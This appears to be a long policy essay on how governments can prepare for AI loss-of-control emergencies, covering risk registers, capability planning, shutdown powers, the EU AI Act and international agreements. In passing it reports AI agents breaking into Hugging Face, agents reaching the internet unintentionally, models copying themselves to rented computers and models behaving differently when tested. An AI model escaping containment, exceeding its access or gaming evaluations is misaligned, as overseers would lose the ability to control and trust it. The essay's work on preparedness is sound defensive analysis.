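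## Planning for events whose likelihood is unknown

A legal power to stop an AI system is of little use without people who can find the right machines at short notice. A government has to pay for those people years in advance, with money that could otherwise go to flood defences or hospital beds. To help them choose, many governments use a risk register, a list of possible emergencies ranked by likelihood and potential harm. This works well for river floods, which happen often enough for experts to estimate when they will recur, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping human control.

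### Why the ranking breaks down

British officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, the worst version that is still plausible, and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. In the assessment that a House of Lords committee examined in 2021, each extra point on either scale meant a tenfold increase, according to UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. A danger's position on the chart therefore showed roughly its likelihood multiplied by its impact.

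Suppose officials are comparing four dangers, and two experts disagree about the last one:

| Danger | Damage if it happens | Chance per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flood | £5 billion | 1 in 20 | £250 million |
| National power failure | £50 billion | 1 in 500 | £100 million |
| Severe heatwave | £1 billion | 1 in 20 | £50 million |
| AI loss of control, first expert | £100 billion | 1 in 100 | £1 billion |
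| AI loss of control, second expert | £100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | £1 million |

Loss of control ranks first on one estimate and last on the other. Averaging the estimates does not help, because the government's priorities would then depend on which kind of average it used, a choice that has nothing to do with AI. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected loss of £500 million and puts loss of control first. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two chances multiplied together, is about 1 in 3,200, which gives £32 million and puts it last.

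Broad categories can hide the size of the disagreement. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) sets out the current British method, which has five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Over five years, the first expert's estimate comes to 4.9%, in the third band, and the second's to 0.005%, in the lowest. The estimates differ a thousandfold but would be only two squares apart on the chart.

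### Dangers that never reach the register

Under earlier Cabinet Office rules, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, a danger had to have a credible chance of occurring within two years to qualify. This generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the coming year. (The document also gives this minimum as 0.00001%, but that is one in ten million.) For attacks, officials could instead show that somebody had the intent and capability to carry one out and that Britain was vulnerable. If a danger did not qualify, sometimes because there was too little evidence to assess it, officials set it aside for later review.

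Mengesha and colleagues argue that the two-year horizon and the likelihood floor exclude the sort of novel, uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. The horizon probably matters more than the floor. Even the sceptical expert's estimate reaches 1 in 100,000, and people who worry about loss of control put the chance far higher. But an expert who expects dangerous systems in four years might see almost no risk in the next two.

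The government now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still only two for malicious threats, because these can change faster. This distinction suits AI badly, because the accidental escape of a model would be assessed over five years even though AI can change just as fast when nobody means any harm. Officials would also have to decide whether a machine can have malicious intent if an AI agent attacked computers on its own initiative.

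For now, they avoid the problem by classing AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assessing it separately. Departments must still show how AI could worsen sudden emergencies, and the guide mentions that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This requirement covers criminals who use AI against a hospital much better than it covers a model that escapes.

### What pandemic planners got wrong

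Before COVID-19, pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register, and officials had a reasonable estimate of its likelihood. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him the chance was 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and that the worst case was 750,000 deaths.

Planners wrongly assumed that any pandemic would resemble influenza. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the assessments included only two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, these were an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people and an outbreak of another new disease that killed 200. There was no scenario between the two, so planners saw no need to prepare separately for a coronavirus that could cause a pandemic. They had based the smaller outbreak on SARS, which spread in 2002 and 2003. Their scientific advisers had called such an outbreak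 likely, but had warned that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further.

Planners also prepared to cope with mass illness instead of stopping its spread, and gave too little thought to testing and contact tracing. They did not properly assess the side effects of a lockdown. The lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. A government that ordered data centres to shut down without studying the consequences would make the same mistake.

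Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that no government could plan for everything and that her office did not realistically have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry accepted that surprises happen, but thought a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS. It recommended using more scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood.

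The evidence for using more scenarios is stronger, since the 3% estimate was sensible and the ranking put pandemics first. But Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to respond to the emergency at first, partly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was (Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

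### Choosing capabilities instead of ranking dangers

Planners face deep uncertainty when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are. One response is to look for choices that would work tolerably well in many of them. Capability-based planning applies this idea to emergencies by asking what a government would need to be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it for AI in August 2026, in three steps:

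1. **Choose varied scenarios.** They took four classes of danger: loss of control, seizures of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each class they picked three features with two possible values and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether a few people or many had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself.
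2. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters decide whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
3. **Apply a stated rule.** The government says what it wants from its capabilities, and the ratings show which ones qualify.

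The choice of rule can change the answer, as this small example with invented ratings shows:

| Capability | AI-assisted attack on hospitals | AI-designed virus | AI agent disables a payment network | Model spreads worldwide and threatens human survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team of agencies and companies | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, but has a substitute |
| Backup systems for hospitals and banks | Helps | No use | Helps | No use |
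| Mass shutdown of data centres | Severe side effects | No use | Severe side effects | Helps, and has no substitute |

Under a "no-regret" rule, the government would pay for the capability that helps in the most scenarios without severe side effects. That is the crisis team, which does so in four scenarios, compared with two for the backup systems and one for the shutdown. Under a "worst-case" rule, which covers only threats to human survival, only the shutdown qualifies because it is the only capability that helps and has no substitute.

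The shutdown's side effects count as severe in two scenarios because it would hurt many people whom the original attack barely threatened, but in the last scenario everybody is already in danger. Mengesha and colleagues' worst-case rule ignores side effects, so a government that used only this rule might acquire a very dangerous power without weighing the harm that power could do. Neither rule uses probabilities, but a minister who thinks the last scenario is practically impossible is unlikely to choose the worst-case rule.

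### What the pilot found

In the pilot, two kinds of coordination ranked highest under most of the rules: mobilising the country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study confirmed this, a government could begin with coordination before deciding how much it cares about the very worst cases. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

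The researchers judged that a government could rarely improvise these capabilities in time. They estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks.

When a loss-of-control scenario requires 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, a government can look well prepared on each one and still usually fail. If it has a 90% chance of having each of the 12 in working order, independently of the others, it will have all 12 only about 28% of the time. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the ratings treat each capability as either indispensable or not. In a real emergency, a weak capability might delay the response by a few days without ruining it.

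The pilot is too small to guide spending because it covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. A complete version with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, each needing several judgements from several experts. The method also does not measure what any particular government can already do. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which examined all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026, could supply that information, but Mengesha and colleagues say it lacks a suitable set of AI scenarios.

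### Triggers, response plans and limits on access

An if-then commitment links a measurable event to a specific response. Unlike a list of capabilities, it specifies when a government should act, and nobody has to predict when the event will happen. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, its developer must delay the release until an outside team has tested the safeguards.

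Such commitments sometimes work. OpenAI, for example, followed its own policy and paused training after it judged Astra a "Critical" cyber risk. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers set different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's February 2026 policy also makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. Thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated, so a test for hacking would not detect a model that was unusually good at manipulating people.

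*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examined how governments and developers would detect a loss of control, escalate the response and contain the system. It found weaknesses at every stage. Detection relied on developers, with little independent checking, and models might behave differently when tested. There was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not contain an advanced system, especially one that had already gained control of significant resources.

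They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular escalation drills, protected channels for whistleblowers, and quick, flexible containment measures. The Hugging Face breach a year later supports their concern about escalation, since OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning in June and let the test continue. Their advice covers loss of control in more depth than the pilot does, but it would be less useful than the pilot to a health ministry preparing for an AI-designed virus.

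Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research group Apollo Research, focus on what people can do before anything goes wrong. Their playbook distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. These distinctions are more useful than a debate over a single definition because each degree calls for different preparation. Response plans matter most for bounded loss of control, since ordinary incident procedures may be enough for a deviation and no emergency plan could reverse an extinction.

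The playbook does not estimate how likely any of these events is. It recommends limiting where organisations use AI, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that schedules repairs for a power company needs sensor readings and a calendar, but it does not need to operate the switches. Withholding that access reduces the possible damage whether the yearly chance of a serious malfunction is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. However, companies have commercial reasons to give agents more access, and OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet that nobody had intended.

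Stix and colleagues argue in their playbook that society will almost certainly face a loss-of-control threat eventually, once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause one. How urgent this is still depends on how likely such a threat is each year. A yearly chance of 1% gives about a 40% chance of at least one in 50 years, while a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 gives 0.05%.

### Bias, budgets and unused plans

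Planners who refuse to assign probabilities can still favour some dangers over others through the scenarios they choose. Suppose somebody adds three more versions of the last scenario to the small example, with the same ratings. Under the no-regret rule, the data centre shutdown then overtakes the backup systems, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The shutdown rises from one scenario in four to four in seven, while the backup systems fall from two in four to two in seven. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. They give the example of the US government's list of emergency capabilities, which was based on 15 disaster scenarios. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the list, and the scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

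To address this bias, they propose publishing the features used to choose scenarios and reviewing the collection regularly. Critics can then see the bias and propose changes, though the bias remains. Planners could also leave out each class of scenario in turn and check whether the ranking changes. In the example, the crisis team ranks first with or without the extra scenarios, so the government can be more confident in that choice than in the order of the other two.

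Finance ministries' objection is harder to answer, because they cannot pay for every useful capability and normally compare costs with expected benefits. Witnesses told the Lords committee that the British Treasury preferred to spend on problems that were already happening. The Treasury also discounts future benefits, which weakens the case for protection that may not be needed for decades. The committee cited research showing that reducing disaster risks saves about four times what it costs on average, but a finance minister can infer little about AI from that figure because there is no comparable record for AI.

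A break-even calculation can narrow the argument without settling on one probability. Suppose a system for shutting down data centres would cost £20 million a year and avert £10 billion of damage in an emergency. It is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 500 a year, so the two experts in the first example would disagree about it. Keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call at each data centre might cost £50,000 a year and could avert the same damage by saving a day. Both experts would pay for the list, because it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of needing it is above 1 in 200,000. Not knowing an event's likelihood is therefore a poor reason to neglect cheap preparations, though it still makes decisions about expensive ones difficult.

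A government may not use a plan even after it has paid for it. British risk assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the Inquiry asked for the plan and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. When COVID-19 arrived, the government chose to rely on an older public health law and a new act instead of using its main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, as the framework for its response. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) advises governments that have approved a plan to distribute it, practise it and keep it up to date.

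Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each kind of AI crisis, which would cost little. But a British government review in 2022 found that the response to new kinds of crisis could stall even with lead departments in place. Some departments were reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was at times reluctant to give it up. The Inquiry wants the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for any emergency that affects the whole country, which would suit a major loss of control over AI better than putting the technology ministry in charge.

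A government could test its arrangements with an unannounced phone call. On a Friday evening, an examiner posing as an engineer would report that a model had copied itself to rented computers, then time how long the report took to reach an official who knew what to do.

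## Whether laws and agreements can keep pace

A new law usually takes years. On 24 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that institutions were adapting too slowly to AI's effects on economies and security, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Scholars call this the pacing problem, which *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) defines as innovation outstripping the capacity to regulate. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who warned in 2011 that one wave of technical change was following another.

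The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Futures Garden's summary, *Collingridge Dilemma*, a new technology is easy to change while nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, investments, careers and lobby groups depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament that acts in a technology's first month knows little about it. The dilemma can also arise when a technology spreads slowly. Cars took decades to spread, which gave legislatures plenty of time, but people had built cities around driving before anyone understood what exhaust fumes did to health.

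The two problems are easy to confuse because ignorance causes some of the delay. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that regulators often wait until a product has found a market, because writing rules for one that soon fails would waste effort. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because new versions appear quickly, the same model spreads across many industries, and its workings are opaque. Regulators may therefore still lack information when the technology has already become hard to change.

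Waiting can still be sensible. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that changing the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. Suppose a legislature is choosing between two rules for AI agents and thinks its favourite is 60% likely to be right. The right rule would avert 100 units of harm, and the wrong one would cause 40. Acting now is worth 44 units on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40). If a year's delay would reveal the right rule, and agents would do 30 units of harm in that year, waiting is worth 70 (100 − 30). But if businesses spend the year building agents into their work, and complying then costs them the equivalent of 40 units, waiting is worth only 30 (70 − 40) and the legislature should act now. A duty to report incidents partly avoids this choice, because it produces the missing information without dictating how anyone builds an agent.

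### Forty months in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, on 1 August 2024. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as ranking job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them much more urgent.

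At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would double about 11 times in 40 months, which multiplies it by about 2,200. If the best models could complete a one-minute task when a government proposed a law, they could complete a 37-hour task when it took effect 40 months later. Growth was slower during the Act's own 40 months. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was one doubling about every seven months, which would multiply task length by about 50 over the same period.

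Neither figure measures AI as a whole. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and its headline figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A hospital that needs a model to be right 99% of the time can infer little from that figure. Other abilities grow in jumps, as hacking did in the AI Security Institute's tests between April and December 2026.

Laws also don't have to improve as fast as AI does to keep up. A duty to report break-ins, for example, applies equally to an agent that works for a minute and one that works for a week. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without new legislation. Both kinds of rule stay current much longer than a list of uses that officials wrote in 2021.

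Much of the Act did not apply when it entered into force. Its duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start in August 2026 for one group of systems and August 2027 for another. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The dates are now December 2027 and August 2028. The delay for the first group is 16 months. At the current rate, task length would grow about 22-fold in that time.

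Missing standards are a capacity problem, but politics also mattered. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British policy institute Chatham House, attributes Europe's wider retreat from regulating technology to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. Faster lawmaking would not have removed any of these pressures and fears.

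### The case that institutions have time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against alarm about the speed of AI. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the spread of those products through society, which they expect to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, which took about 40 years. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

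They also argue that an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to control, so organisations will have many chances to limit damage. They want governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same failures.

Governments have also acted quickly in past emergencies. The US Congress authorised a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the British Parliament passed its coronavirus act in six days in March 2020. In May 2017, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. These responses relied heavily on existing institutions and skills,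 and lasting rules took much longer. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform, became law 22 months after Lehman failed.

A more recent emergency tested existing security channels against AI. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Normally the finder keeps such a flaw secret until the fix is ready, but this time word leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass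 attacks.

The existing channels coped without a new law or a special AI agency, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The comparison with WannaCry is less reassuring. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, whereas working attacks on PHP appeared within five days of the fix. An organisation that took a month to update its software would have escaped WannaCry but been exposed to the PHP attackers for more than three weeks.

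Some forecasters expect major change much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, both could happen at about the time Europe's first high-risk duties begin. But their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, and they have just moved their dates so far that they may have to move them again.

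Adoption data give some support to both sides. AI seems to be spreading very fast inside at least one company that builds it, but its effect on the wider economy is still hard to see. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Across American business, output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

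Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with dangers that arise from adoption, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice, but it offers little protection against other dangers. OpenAI's research model had no customers when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a criminal can use an open-weight model on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest for dangers that arise inside developers' own laboratories, where the law also has the least reach.

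### What governments have agreed

Agreements between countries usually take longer than national laws, but on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot carry out the measures alone (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The European Union took more than three years to pass the AI Act, even with just 27 members and a shared legislature. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading countries.

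The United Nations can include countries that other forums leave out. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, included 111 countries that had never taken part in a discussion on AI. But GDN Online reports that the dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken texts.

Both governments and companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The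 United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signers, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The most useful promise in the Paris Call covers something the proposed AI Kill Switch Act leaves out. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which would apply to tests like the one that went wrong in July. Other promises are weaker:

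- Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
- Signers will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country that has none.
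- They commit to sharing warnings in principle, but on a new mechanism for doing so they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The text sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Many countries would also have few warnings to share. In the World Internet Conference assessment, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

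Macron argues that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, similarly wants to make buying a model conditional on having the power to cut it off in an emergency. Barbados is too small to insist on this alone, but a group of countries with large markets could, even if the American government never signed anything.

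The American government currently prefers self-regulation. In September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Trump argues that controlling the pace of American research would help China, and the White House reportedly told the G20 group of large economies to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Britain, which hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree principles for AI, will have to overcome this American objection.

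China and the United States have different reasons to resist a binding agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, while China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' parameters and training. The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Contacts between scientists have been easier to maintain. Researchers from both countries have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety since 2023, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit such exchanges with building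 some consensus on unacceptable risks.

### Whether progress needs a crisis

Because of this deadlock, Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid international progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. They blame incentives, not a lack of foresight, so on their account better concepts alone would not produce an agreement. A crisis gives governments more to lose by not acting and weakens the people who can block a decision. Officials then use whatever institutions and drafts they already have. For example, after the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, countries took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was already nearly 30 years old.

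Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of success is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when all the major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, and existing institutions had the authority to act. The WannaCry ransomware attack led to reforms in Britain but to little international governance, because no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation, with more than seven million recorded deaths, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. The researchers find that the pandemic left few or no lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats.

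Governments could easily struggle to cooperate in an AI crisis, as they did during COVID-19. Officials might not know at first whom to blame, as in the *Robot Insurgency* exercises, and a real government might never convince its rivals once it found out. The harm might also fall mainly on one country, which others could see as an advantage. Experts would struggle to convince some governments, since Trump has called talk of AI risks a hoax.

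The evidence that progress needs a crisis is also limited. The study examines three crises, chosen because the responses to them differed, so it cannot show how often crises lead to reform. The European Union's AI Act is a counterexample because it passed without an AI disaster, although the later delays suggest that such laws can lose support without a crisis to sustain it.

Relying on a crisis would be dangerous even if the theory were right. The first serious crisis might be irreversible, and then nobody could use its lessons. A less severe one might lead frightened governments to create sweeping shutdown powers without safeguards. Poorer countries could have rules imposed on them, as happened after the 2008 financial crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting for a crisis, and warn that governments that wait without preparing will probably get badly designed rules.

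One recommendation is to draft agreements now, with a fixed core and optional parts that negotiators can adapt to events. The 2016 Kigali agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, is a precedent. An American-led draft had been ready for years before politics allowed countries to agree.

A notification agreement like the one that followed Chernobyl would be a good place to start. It could require a government to warn another within, say, 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory had entered the other's networks. Neither the United States nor China would have to slow its research or open its models to inspectors, and the text could be short enough to finish within Guterres's year.
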